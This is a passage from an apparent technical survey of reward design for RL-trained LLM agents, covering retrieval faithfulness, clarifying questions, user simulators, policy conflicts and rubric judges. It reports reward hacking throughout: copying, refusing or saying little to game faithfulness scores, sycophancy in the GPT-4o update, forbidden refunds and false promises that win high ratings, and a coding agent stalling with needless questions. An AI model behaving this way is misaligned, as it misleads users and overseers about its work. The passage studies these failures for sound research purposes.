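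| Correct, from memory, without searching | −0.25 | 0.75 |

Without the gate, a correct answer from memory earns a higher reward than a wrong answer that the documents support. The gate reverses this order. That is sensible for a medical agent whose readers need to check its reasons, but a retailer should be aware that the gate could favor a wrong reply based on the old 14-day policy.

The full reward cut fabrication to 4.7% without reducing accuracy.

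| Training | Accuracy | Fabricated claims | Accuracy with irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 69.6% | 16.5% | 61.3% |
| Reward for the answer only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 69.4% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 58.5% |

A score for how well the model's claims matched those that physicians wanted to see rose from 58.7 under the answer-only reward to 82.6 under the full reward, so the model did not reduce fabrication by leaving out evidence. Fabrication followed the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model, at 15.2% after imitation, 30.5% with the answer-only reward and 4.3% with the full reward.

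For the last column, the researchers replaced the retrieved text with text for other questions. The model trained only on answers still got 69.4% right, so it had largely been answering from memory. The model with the full reward fell to 58.5%, which is good evidence that the documents influenced its answers, although the reward checks only whether the documents support the answer. The size of the drops is less certain, because the normal accuracies match those for the full test sets, while the test with irrelevant text covered 800 questions. The result also shows that a model that relies on its documents does worse when the search fails.

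Removing the gate but keeping the separate faithfulness term raised fabrication to 12.8%. Removing both raised it to 28.5% but hardly changed accuracy. Removing the reward for relevant searches lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and raised fabrication to 6.5%. When the imitation stage trained the model to imitate the retrieved text as well as its own reasoning and searches, fabrication ended at 9.2%.

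Raising the faithfulness weight further, from 0.5 to 1.0, slightly improved the match with the physicians' claims, to 86.2, but accuracy fell by about a point and the model began giving hedged answers.

### Checking the steps before the answer

An agent can ignore the retrieved documents in its reasoning and still give a faithful final answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces VERITAS, which scores three transitions in agentic search. The paper compares scorers on Search-R1, a search agent trained to give correct answers, using real search questions from Natural Questions.

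| Transition | What the score measures | Scorers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning to search | Whether the reasoning motivates the query | Judge and entailment model | 94.7% |
| Retrieved text to reasoning | Whether the reasoning uses the text properly | Judge and smaller reward model | 88.0% |
| Reasoning to answer | Whether the reasoning supports the answer | Text match and entailment model | 75.6% |

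The two scorers agreed on 94.7% of the searches, but they would have agreed on about 89% by chance because each passed well over 90%. For the step from reasoning to answer, the entailment model passed 58.3% of cases and the text match passed 80.8%. Zhou and colleagues read examples and found that the entailment model often rejected short answers that did follow from the reasoning, so they kept the text match.

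Two versions of Search-R1 show that accuracy is a poor guide to these steps. One was trained only with a reward for correct answers, and the other also had a reward for correct format. They answered 48.0% and 48.8% of the questions correctly, but the judge found that the first used the retrieved text properly in 68.5% of cases and the second in only 24.1%. The second version often went straight to its next query after reading search results, and it kept searching until it reached the limit and had to answer. The low score measures what the model wrote down, so the text may still have influenced its answers, but that doesn't help a company that wants to audit the reasoning.

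For training, Zhou and colleagues needed a cheaper judge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples of the step from retrieved text to reasoning, and used 24,000 of them to train a 14-billion-parameter reward model. One of the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand and agreed with the small model on 91% of them and with Claude on 85%. The reward was then

R = correct answer + 0.05 × use of retrieved text + 0.02 × support for the answer

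The reward left out the step from reasoning to search, which already scored highly. With only the first two terms, the average score for faithful use of retrieved text rose from 0.608 to 0.697 across seven question sets, and accuracy rose from 0.431 to 0.447. Adding the third term gave an accuracy of 0.445. The faithfulness gain is weaker evidence than the accuracy gain because the reward model used in training also measured faithfulness. The accuracy gain is small, but that model did not measure it, and three repeated runs gave accuracies of 0.442 to 0.446.

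When the faithfulness reward applied from the start of training, the score for using retrieved text reached 0.766, but accuracy was only 0.433. Rewarding only answers for the first pass through the data and then phasing in the faithfulness reward worked better. Zhou and colleagues think the early reward kept the model from exploring different ways to search.

FaithRL, which Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) present in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, scores every sentence of the reasoning. A small detector checks each sentence against the documents, and the reward for that sentence is

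−1 if the final answer is wrong
−1 if the answer is right but the documents don't support the sentence
max(0, 1 − 0.2 L) if the answer is right and the documents support the sentence

L is the number of times the reasoning has restated the same earlier sentence. Without this deduction, the model could be rewarded for true sentences that add nothing. A separate penalty discourages repeated phrases. In the kettle task, a correct refund might follow the reasoning "The kettle arrived broken. The rules allow a refund. The manufacturer will pay us back." If no document mentions the manufacturer, the sentences score 1, 1 and −1.

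FaithRL also changes which attempts the model makes. When the detector finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the reasoning off just before that sentence and has the model continue from there. Training can then compare two continuations of the same supported beginning.

FaithRL worked well on small models that answer from a given text. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of faithful answers rose from 66.2% to 79.8%, and an accuracy score based on word overlap rose from 44.9 to 62.3. GRPO on answers alone reached 77.3% faithfulness, but accuracy fell to 38.7 and unsupported reasoning became more common. Most of FaithRL's gain in faithfulness depended on the new continuations, since rewarding sentences without them raised faithfulness to only 67.2%.

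Faulty reasoning can matter even when the answer is right, because it can lead to unfaithful answers to later questions. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the unsupported steps, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 59.5% of them unfaithfully. This overstates the usual risk, because the researchers kept the hardest of five questions for each case. Still, an error about the manufacturer that is harmless when handling a refund could do real harm if the customer next asks about the warranty.

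### One verdict for the whole answer

Checking every claim or sentence is slow, and partial credit gives the policy many small ways to raise its score. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler binary retrieval-augmented reward. A program retrieves documents relevant to the finished answer, and a judging model compares the whole answer with them. The reward is 0 if the judge finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The policy answers without seeing these documents, so the reward targets factual errors in general rather than the use of retrieved evidence.

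They compared it with VeriScore, which rewards the share of claims that the documents support. The table shows results in percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval uses general requests and measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
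| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten skill tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The ten tests cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming. The binary reward did little damage to the model's scores on any of them, though one instruction-following score fell by two points. The researchers also had a rule to stop training if any skill fell by more than 10%, which may have helped. The model trained with VeriScore had learned to write general statements that were easy to support but not very useful, which may explain its lower result on AlpacaEval.

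The binary reward has a serious gap for a company agent. It penalizes only contradictions, so a promise that the money will arrive in two days earns full reward if no document mentions payment times. A developer could keep the single verdict but require the documents to support every claim. Under this stricter rule, every attempt in a group might score 0 early in training.

### Ways to raise the score without better answers

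A reward may count a claim as supported if just one cited passage supports it, so an agent can search widely and cite everything it finds. The MedAgent-R1 reward deducts 0.0125 per search, up to eight searches. Removing the deduction raised fabrication only from 4.7% to 5.8%, so the problem was small in that setting. A much larger deduction could teach an agent to skip searches it needs, as the finance agent did when it never opened the inbox. Scoring the share of citations that support their claims would penalize excessive citation more directly, but would require more calls to the checker.

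If a faithfulness score only checks for contradictions, an agent can score well by retrieving nothing. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers based on retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness, while answers written without any passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing for them to contradict. Requiring support for claims fixes this. Under the MedAgent-R1 formula, an agent that doesn't search has nothing to cite and gets −0.5 for faithfulness. An agent that makes no claims gets the same penalty, which would be unfair if it were only asking for an order number, so developers should switch this component off for messages without factual claims. With the binary reward, the scoring program does the retrieval, so the policy can't avoid the check by not searching.

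An agent can also avoid errors by saying little, which is partly desirable. After training with the binary reward, biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Chen, Asai and colleagues kept the answers informative with a KL penalty, which deducts reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the original model. In a test with a weak penalty, the model wrote very short answers with few errors but little information. Tripling the penalty prevented this, but a strong penalty also limits useful changes.

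Copying is harder to stop, because copied sentences almost always pass a check for whether the retrieved passages support them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 9-billion-parameter model for the share of its sentences that the passages supported. On one question set, the share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 72.8% and answers shrank from 74 words to 14. The faithfulness score rose from 87.1 to 98.9, but the share of expected short answers that appeared in the model's responses fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

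They write the reward as

R = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a)

where ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied sentences and of the model's own sentences that the passages support. Suppose the passages support 98% of copied sentences and 88% of the model's own. Copying half the answer then raises the reward from 0.88 to 0.93, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

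The obvious countermeasures led to other shortcuts. This table gives averages over five question sets for the same model. "Own errors" is the share of sentences in the model's own words that the passages don't support.

| Training | Own errors | Supported own sentences per answer | Copied words | Words per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 97 | 4.9% |
| Faithfulness reward with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 83 | 23.3% |
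| Faithfulness reward with copying penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 29 | 79.7% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 109 | 0.2% |

The copying penalty produced the fewest errors because the model refused to answer most questions. Authored-Sentence Credit, Pham and colleagues' method, gives credit to a sentence only if less than half of its words come from copied runs of five words or more, the passages support it, and the question alone is not enough to support it. The method then calculates an advantage for each sentence by comparing it with all the sentences in the group. Under ordinary GRPO, a copied sentence gets the same advantage as the rest of its answer, and training encouraged copied sentences almost as often as supported sentences in the model's own words.

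Across four models and five question sets, the new method reduced errors in sentences written in the model's own words by a median of 38% and increased the number of such sentences that were supported by 46%. People who checked one of the models found that the passages didn't support 24.8% of its sentences, down from 33.2%. Two judging models rated the answers about as highly as those from before training. The method needs one extra call to the checker for each sentence in the model's own words, and it counts even a close paraphrase as the model's own words.

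Some companies should allow copying. A retailer may want the agent to quote the exact refund rule, since a small difference in wording can change what the customer is entitled to. But the quotation alone doesn't tell the owner of the kettle whether the rule applies on day 20. For such messages, a reasonable compromise is to allow one quotation without penalty and give credit only for the sentences that apply the rule.

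### When the documents don't contain the answer

Authored-Sentence Credit almost eliminated refusals, which is a fault when the passages don't answer the question. Pham and colleagues report that in those cases their judge preferred the original model's refusal. The binary reward errs toward refusal, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so earns 1, the same as a correct answer.

On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model trained with the binary reward declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers required the model to answer every question, it was as accurate as before, so it hadn't lost its knowledge.

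This good result depends on the KL penalty, because the reward by itself favours declining every time. A policy with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.8 if it answers and 1 if it declines. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and declining scores a, then answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is greater than a. A retailer could set a at 0.9 for questions about refunds and at 0.5 for advice on removing limescale. TruthRL, which Nie and colleagues describe, also uses three levels of reward to encourage a model to decline when uncertain.

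With company documents, the developer can be more exact, because it is possible to find out in advance whether the documents contain the answer.

| Response | Documents contain the answer | Documents lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer that the documents support | 1 | – |
| States that the documents lack the answer | 0 | 1 |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 |

Developers can easily create unanswerable tasks by taking a question with a known answer and removing the relevant document from the search index. As with requests that need no function call, the training data should include enough answerable and unanswerable tasks, but the numbers need not be equal, as Scale AI's contract agent showed.

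The reward must depend on what the whole collection contains, not just on what the agent finds. Otherwise, an agent could make one careless search, find nothing, and earn full reward for declining. When a document is removed, its older versions must be removed too. If an older 14-day refund policy stays in the index, the agent may find it and tell the customer that it is too late for a refund, and a faithfulness check would accept the reply.

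## Alignment with what the user wants

An agent can make a valid call and give a faithful answer without doing what the customer wanted. In the vague version of the kettle task, the customer writes only "can you sort it out?" Suppose they want a replacement kettle by the weekend. A refund would be valid and well supported, but it would be the wrong choice because it takes five days to reach their bank, while they could spend store credit at once.

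| | In the vague kettle task |
|---|---|
| Literal request | "Can you sort it out?" |
| Latent goal | Another kettle by the weekend |
| Stated satisfaction | The rating the customer gives after the conversation |
| Company's rules | A full refund or store credit for customers who write within 30 days |

Any of these can conflict with the others. A customer may rate a friendly conversation highly, then discover the next day that the money is going to the wrong place. A customer may also want something the rules forbid.

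### Scoring a goal that the agent can't see

In live use nobody can observe the latent goal directly. In training, the developer can write the goal first and build the conversation around it. As in τ-bench, only the model that plays the customer, the user simulator, receives the goal. When the conversation ends, a program or a judging model that knows the goal scores the result. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, write the score of an attempt τ for a customer with goal G as

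U(τ, G) = R(τ, G) − Σ c(z)

where R measures how well the result serves the goal and c(z) is the cost of asking question z. For the kettle, R could be a check of the final records with a different target for each goal, such as 89.00 of store credit for the customer who needs a new kettle soon.

The agent has to do well on average across all the goals that fit what the customer has said, so the training data should pair the same opening message with different goals. If every simulated customer who writes "can you sort it out?" wants a refund, the policy will earn full reward for issuing refunds without asking what the customer wants, and will learn to do so.

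An agent rewarded only for the final result is slow to learn that a good question helped, as with any early step in a long attempt. Three recent methods credit questions more directly.

### IntentRL: does the question match a hidden intent?

A deep research agent may read web pages for half an hour before it writes a report, so misunderstanding the request can waste a lot of time. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to question the user before the research starts. They took 50 detailed requests from the DeepResearch Bench benchmark and removed the specifics. They used the removed details, along with preferences implied by the benchmark's grading criteria, as hidden intents. They then branched over possible answers to expand the 50 requests into 371 sequences of questions, with 2,347 turns in total.

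Each question earns

R = 2 × R_con + R_fmt if there is no penalty
R = −2 × P + R_fmt if there is a penalty

- R_con is the highest similarity in meaning between the question and any hidden intent that is due at that point, with 1 for an identical meaning.
- R_fmt is 1 if the agent asks one thing, 0.5 if it asks two and 0 if it asks more.
- P adds up the penalties. A repeated question costs 2 × (earlier repeats + 1), and an irrelevant one costs the number of earlier irrelevant questions. A third penalty applies to questions that merely restate the request.

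If the question "Would you prefer a refund or store credit?" has a similarity of 0.8 to the hidden intent, it earns 2 × 0.8 + 1 = 2.6. Asking it again earns −2 × 2 + 1 = −3, and asking it a third time earns −7. An irrelevant question with a similarity of 0.1 earns 1.2 the first time, because the formula counts only earlier offences, and −1 the second time.

Training used GRPO on two sets of data. The first contained recorded dialogues, and the second added dialogues with a user simulator, which flags repeated and irrelevant questions by rule and otherwise answers from the list of hidden intents. The penalties applied only with the second set. Without them, the share of questions that matched a hidden intent fell from 36.4% to 12.7%.

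With up to nine turns, the trained model's questions uncovered 27.5% of the hidden intents, while those built into OpenAI's research product uncovered 7.0%. (One passage in the paper swaps the definitions of these two measures, but only this reading fits how they change in longer dialogues.) Reports from OpenAI's agent scored 36.6 overall on the benchmark without questions, 40.3 with the agent's own questions and 44.9 with IntentRL's.

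This probably overstates the benefit for real users, because the simulator's hidden intents came partly from the criteria used to grade the reports. A good question could therefore reveal some of those criteria. On a benchmark based on real user profiles, IntentRL still gave the highest personalization scores with all four research agents, but it led the best competing method by 0.05 to 0.22 points, on scores of about 6 to 7.

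The reward for a question is also the same whether or not the user's reply changes the report, and it includes no penalty for taking up the user's time. Nine questions may be acceptable before half an hour of research, but not before an 89.00 refund.

### CIGAsk: does the reply make the right answer more likely?

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, score the reply that a question produces. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen copy of a model, one that training never changes, to estimate the probability of the correct answer y* with and without the customer's reply:

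IG = log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without it)

Suppose the correct action is store credit, and the frozen model gives it a probability of 0.4 before the customer answers the agent's question and 0.95 afterwards. The information gain is log(0.95 / 0.4) = 0.87. Training limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the question earns 0.26. Asking "Could you tell me more?" instead might get only "it's broken, please sort it out", which would leave the probability at 0.4 and the gain at 0.

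The information-gain term can't help if the agent never asks anything. A second term therefore adds 0.3 when the agent asks about an ambiguous request, and deducts 0.3 when it asks about a clear request or fails to ask about an ambiguous one. Not asking about a clear request earns 0. A third term scores the final answer by its word overlap with the reference. Li and colleagues normalise the information gain separately from the other two terms and apply it at the question, while the other two apply to the whole rollout.

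They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the simulated user and at most three questions per conversation. The main test, PACIFIC, contains questions about financial tables, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" for a table that covers two years. The table below shows results from single runs of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
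|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity bonus mostly determines how often the model asks questions, while information gain makes the questions more useful. Freezing the scoring model was essential, because the answer score fell to 0.607 when the model in training scored its own questions.

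Unnecessary questions are a bigger problem than the last column suggests, because only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. If the test has that mix, the request was clear in about 61% of the conversations where the full method asks a question. The same method on Gemma-2-9B asked in only 3.1% of clear cases and 81.3% of ambiguous ones, so the rate of unnecessary questions depends heavily on the starting model. A company should measure this rate on its own mix of requests.

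CIGAsk needs a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training task. Companies can get both by writing each task's hidden goal first, because they will then know which action is right and whether the opening message reveals it.

### CLEAT: would the agent have managed without asking?

A reply can make the right answer clearer to a frozen model even though the agent in training would have acted correctly anyway. Huang and colleagues compare asking with what the current policy would do by itself:

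g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Here h is the conversation so far, Q is the expected score if the agent asks question z first, and V is the expected score if it simply proceeds, in which case the policy may still ask its own questions later.

To estimate g, the value of a question, the program makes copies of a conversation at a given point, all with the same hidden goal. In some copies it inserts the question and the simulated customer's reply, and in the others it lets the policy continue. The estimate is the average score of the first set minus the average score of the second.

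The same copies train two models. A small controller learns to predict the value of a question from the conversation alone. The policy learns from an advantage. For a copy with the question, the advantage is its score minus the average score of the copies without the question. For a copy without the question, it is the copy's score minus the average score of the *other* copies without the question. The controller helps choose which questions to test next, and a correction to the weights stops this choice from distorting the policy's training. In use, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value only if that value is above zero.

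Suppose 60% of customers who write "can you sort it out?" want a refund and 40% want store credit. The policy receives a reward of 1 for the right payment and 0 for the wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question it asks. It issues a refund unless it asks, in which case it follows the customer's reply.

| Opening message | Question | Proceed | Ask | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Refund or store credit?" | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
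| Vague | "What matters most in a kettle: speed, price or looks?" | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Clear request for a refund | "Refund or store credit?" | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

If the three answers to the question about kettles are equally likely, asking it gives the agent log 3 = 1.10 nats of information about the customer, against 0.67 for the choice of payment. A reward for learning about the customer in general would therefore be higher for the kettle question, even though that question is useless. CIGAsk avoids this mistake by counting only information about the right answer.

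The value of asking also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the customer could easily swap the refund for store credit, a wrong payment might be worth 0.8 instead of 0. Proceeding would then score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, slightly more than the 0.90 for asking. The value also depends on the policy. One that ignores replies would score 0.50 after asking, so asking would be worth −0.10 until the policy was trained to use the answer. This is why Huang and colleagues keep updating the controller. Freezing it early lowered results by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

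Comparing asking with guessing for a single customer can be misleading. Asking scores 0.1 less when the customer wants a refund, because the policy's guess is right, but 0.9 more when the customer wants store credit. The true value of asking, +0.30, appears only in the average over many customers, which is another reason to vary the hidden goals behind the same message.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT completed 63.7% of a set of travel tasks, compared with 42.3% for ordinary GRPO and 50.5% for imitation, the best alternative. The trained policy reached 59.5% without the controller, so most of the improvement came from the policy. On τ²-bench, the gains over the best alternative were only 0.8 to 2.5 points. Results varied by 1.3 to 2 points between the three training runs, so these gains could be due to chance.

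CLEAT is the best match for a support agent because it penalizes the agent for using the customer's time and gives no credit for questions the agent didn't need to ask. But it requires software that can restart a conversation from any point, which is possible in a sandbox but not with real customers.

### Learning from real customers' reactions

A company with live traffic can also score the agent by how customers react. This avoids having to invent goals, but the reactions are ambiguous.

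| Reaction | Encouraging explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | The agent solved the problem | The agent was flattering, or gave away too much |
| No repeated request | The agent solved the problem | The customer gave up |
| Abandoned session | The customer had what they needed | The customer lost patience |

A reward model trained on user ratings can predict future ratings very well without measuring whether replies help users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how likely a reply is to get a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, the predicted rate correlated at 0.95 with the rate among live users, and these reactions were also associated with users staying longer. But the paper concludes that this reward, used alone, would give too much weight to a positive tone.

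OpenAI ran into this problem with a GPT-4o update released on 25 April 2025, which it began withdrawing three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that good ratings in live comparisons persuaded OpenAI to launch it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

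A retailer's agent can please customers by making concessions, much as a chatbot can please users with flattery. Customers will probably rate a refund that the rules forbid above a polite refusal, so if the reward is the rating, GRPO will make forbidden refunds more likely. Checking whether the customer writes again within a week would catch an agent that promised money and never sent it, but not one that refunded too much, because that customer has no reason to complain.

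A reward based on users' reactions can also make an agent too cautious. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which sells a programming tool, trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses. According to a summary on daily.dev, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, because a bad edit could earn a negative reward and a question postponed that risk. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that Cursor changed how the reward treated such questions. One way to do this is to penalize each question explicitly, as CLEAT does.

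Live reactions seem most useful for finding problems and checking whether a trained agent has improved. A company that trains on them should combine them with a check of its records, which can detect a payment that pleased the customer but broke the rules.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Simulated customers are easier for an agent to deal with than human ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench. The same agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

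The simulators were more polite than people and gave more information at once. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. On an index that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The people were also playing a role, so the gap between simulators and actual customers could be larger.

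Simulators also make different decisions from people. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used records of real conversations with merchants, in which 51.2% of customers left their contact details. General-purpose models playing the same customers did so in 5.8% to 79.7% of conversations. In *CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026), simulated shoppers received lists of preferences and dealbreakers. Even the best model chose consistently with its list only 73.1% of the time, partly because the salesperson's tone swayed the shoppers. An agent trained against such shoppers could learn to be persuasive instead of finding the right product.

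The best evidence on how this affects training comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant identically except for the user simulator. One simulator was a model instructed to act as a user, and another was the same model after it had been trained to imitate real users' messages. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the reply they preferred at each turn.

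The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator beat the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the simulator built from real messages won 58.1%. The first assistant appeared to improve from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested with its own simulator, but it scored only 72.9 with the more realistic one. Using a larger role-playing model didn't significantly help. On a separate benchmark, the choice of simulator made no significant difference in mathematics and programming, where the answer depends less on the conversation.

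These results favor simulators based on real messages, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that specialised simulators were less like people on τ-bench than most general models. The tasks probably explain the difference, since a simulator can wander a little without harm in open conversation but has to keep to an exact goal in a support task. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* that simulators trained on real messages often fail to keep to the goal, while prompted models keep to it but sound artificial. They trained their own simulator, UserLM-2.0, with rewards for both staying on task and sounding natural, and 46.2% of its conversations passed both tests, against 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

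A simulator that misstates its goal penalizes an agent for doing what the customer asked. Li and colleagues saw this when they replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter simulator. In eight cases they checked by hand, the simulator's answer matched its hidden intent only once. When the agent asked which expense the user meant, for example, the simulator named the wrong one. The trained agent's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and it asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. A 7-billion-parameter simulator matched its hidden intent in all eight cases, and the agent trained with it scored 0.783.

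Beyond that level of competence, a simulator's size is a poor guide to how well it trains an agent. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter simulator and another with a 120-billion-parameter simulator, both on retail tasks. Early in training, each agent outperformed the other when paired with the simulator it had trained with. Later that pattern disappeared, and the two agents' average scores differed by only 1.5 points.

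*MIMESIS* (2026) reports that training its user simulator on 13 categories of realistic user behaviour raised the simulator's score on one measure of human likeness from 73.9 to 80.2. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses the simulator's own rating of each reply as the reward, which trained a small assistant better than an outside judge did. Using such ratings to train a support agent needs care. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave much higher ratings than people did for how human the agent seemed and how willing a user would be to use it again.

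A developer can reduce these risks with moderate effort by discarding rollouts in which the simulated customer contradicts the hidden goal, and by instructing the simulator to reveal details only when the agent asks for them. The final evaluation should use a simulator that was not used in training, and a smaller test with people should follow.

### When the rules forbid what the customer wants

Suppose the kettle's owner writes on day 45 and wants a refund. The 30-day limit has passed, but the rules now offer a free repair. The agent might respond in four ways.

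| Response | Customer gets the refund | Likely first rating | Payment records correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds 89.00 | Yes | High | No |
| Explains the limit and offers the repair | No | Medium | Yes |
| "Sorry, no refund" | No | Low | Yes |
| Promises a refund but pays nothing | No | High | Yes |

The second response is clearly the best, but none of the three measures scores it above all the others. Rewarding the agent for granting the customer's wish or for getting a high rating favors a forbidden payment or a false promise. Checking the payment records gives a helpful explanation, a curt refusal and a lie the same score.

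One view is that a correct refusal serves the customer's intent as far as anyone could. τ-bench takes roughly this approach, since its target records follow the rules and an agent that rightly refuses can earn full marks. CustomerSim applies the same principle to shoppers, for whom leaving without buying is correct when the salesperson has offered nothing suitable. The argument for this view is that an agent shouldn't lose marks for not doing something it had no right to do. Scoring this way also gives the agent a reason to look for the best permitted alternative.

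The opposing view treats the rules as a separate constraint. The customer wanted 89.00 and didn't get it. Calling that a success hides information the company may want, such as how many people its 30-day limit turns away. A single success score also makes it hard to notice an agent that refuses too readily. Zhou, Sun and colleagues similarly object that τ-bench's pass-or-fail reward can't distinguish completing a task from correctly refusing it. Their survey therefore included a separate answer for tasks that company policy had prevented. The Salesforce tests by Banerjee and colleagues likewise counted respected prohibitions separately from completed tasks.

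People's judgements in that survey often disagreed with the reward. They considered 70.6% of the failed attempts successful, but this is weaker evidence against the reward than it seems, because a customer can't see an error in the company's database, and some of τ-bench's answer keys were wrong. They also considered 33% of the passed attempts unsuccessful or only partly successful, though some of these may be correct refusals.

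The disagreement has little effect on training. Suppose a refund is worth 1 to the customer, the repair 0.7 and a bare refusal 0. On the first view, the repair earns 1 because it is the best permitted result. On the second, it earns 0.7 for intent, and a separate rule makes the whole reward 0 if the agent makes any forbidden payment. Both versions produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any constant that multiplies every reward in the group. Training does depend on the forbidden refund scoring below the repair and the repair scoring above the bare refusal.

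The second condition depends on how the developer writes the latent goal. If the goal is "get a refund", all three responses without a payment score 0, and the agent is not rewarded for mentioning the repair. If it is "have a working kettle without paying for another", the repair achieves most of it. The goal should describe what the customer needs the refund for and assign a value to each permitted result. A faithfulness check can catch the false promise if it treats the payment records as a document.

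Reporting the two scores separately seems better, even when training combines them. A company can then see whether customers leave disappointed because the agent served them badly or because the rules allowed nothing better. Training should include customers who write on day 20 as well as day 45, so that the agent can't score well by refusing everyone.

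## Rewards given by a judging model, and how policies exploit them

When a customer asks for a refund on a kettle after the deadline, the payment records are the same whether the agent replies with a helpful explanation or a curt refusal. A judging model can distinguish the two replies if it is told what to look for. Developers usually provide a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and a program turns the answers into a reward.

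### From a rubric to a number

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical weighted sum, in which good properties have positive weights and bad ones have negative weights:

R = (weights of good properties present + weights of bad properties absent) / sum of all weights

The formula ignores the minus signs when it adds up the weights. A rubric for the clear version of the kettle task, in which the customer asks for a refund in time, might be:

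| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The payment records show one refund of 89.00 on order 4417 | 4 |
| The reply states the amount and the order number | 2 |
| The reply explains that the customer wrote within the 30-day limit | 2 |
| The reply says when the money should arrive | 1 |
| The reply advertises other products | −1 |

An agent that makes the refund and explains it fully scores 10/10. An agent that writes the same reply without making the refund scores 6/10, which is higher than the 5/10 for an agent that makes the refund but writes only "Done". If the judge sees only the reply and treats it as true, the false reply scores 10/10.

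Raising the refund's weight from 4 to 6 would rank the two attempts correctly, but the false reply would still earn half the maximum. Equal weights would be worse. Mehta and colleagues use them, rewarding their support agent with the share of criteria it meets, which would give the false reply 0.8 and the bare refund 0.4.

Some criteria matter only if others are met. For example, saying when money should arrive is worthless if no money is coming. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) records which criteria depend on others and gives no credit for a criterion whose prerequisite has failed.

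### When the judge gives credit by mistake

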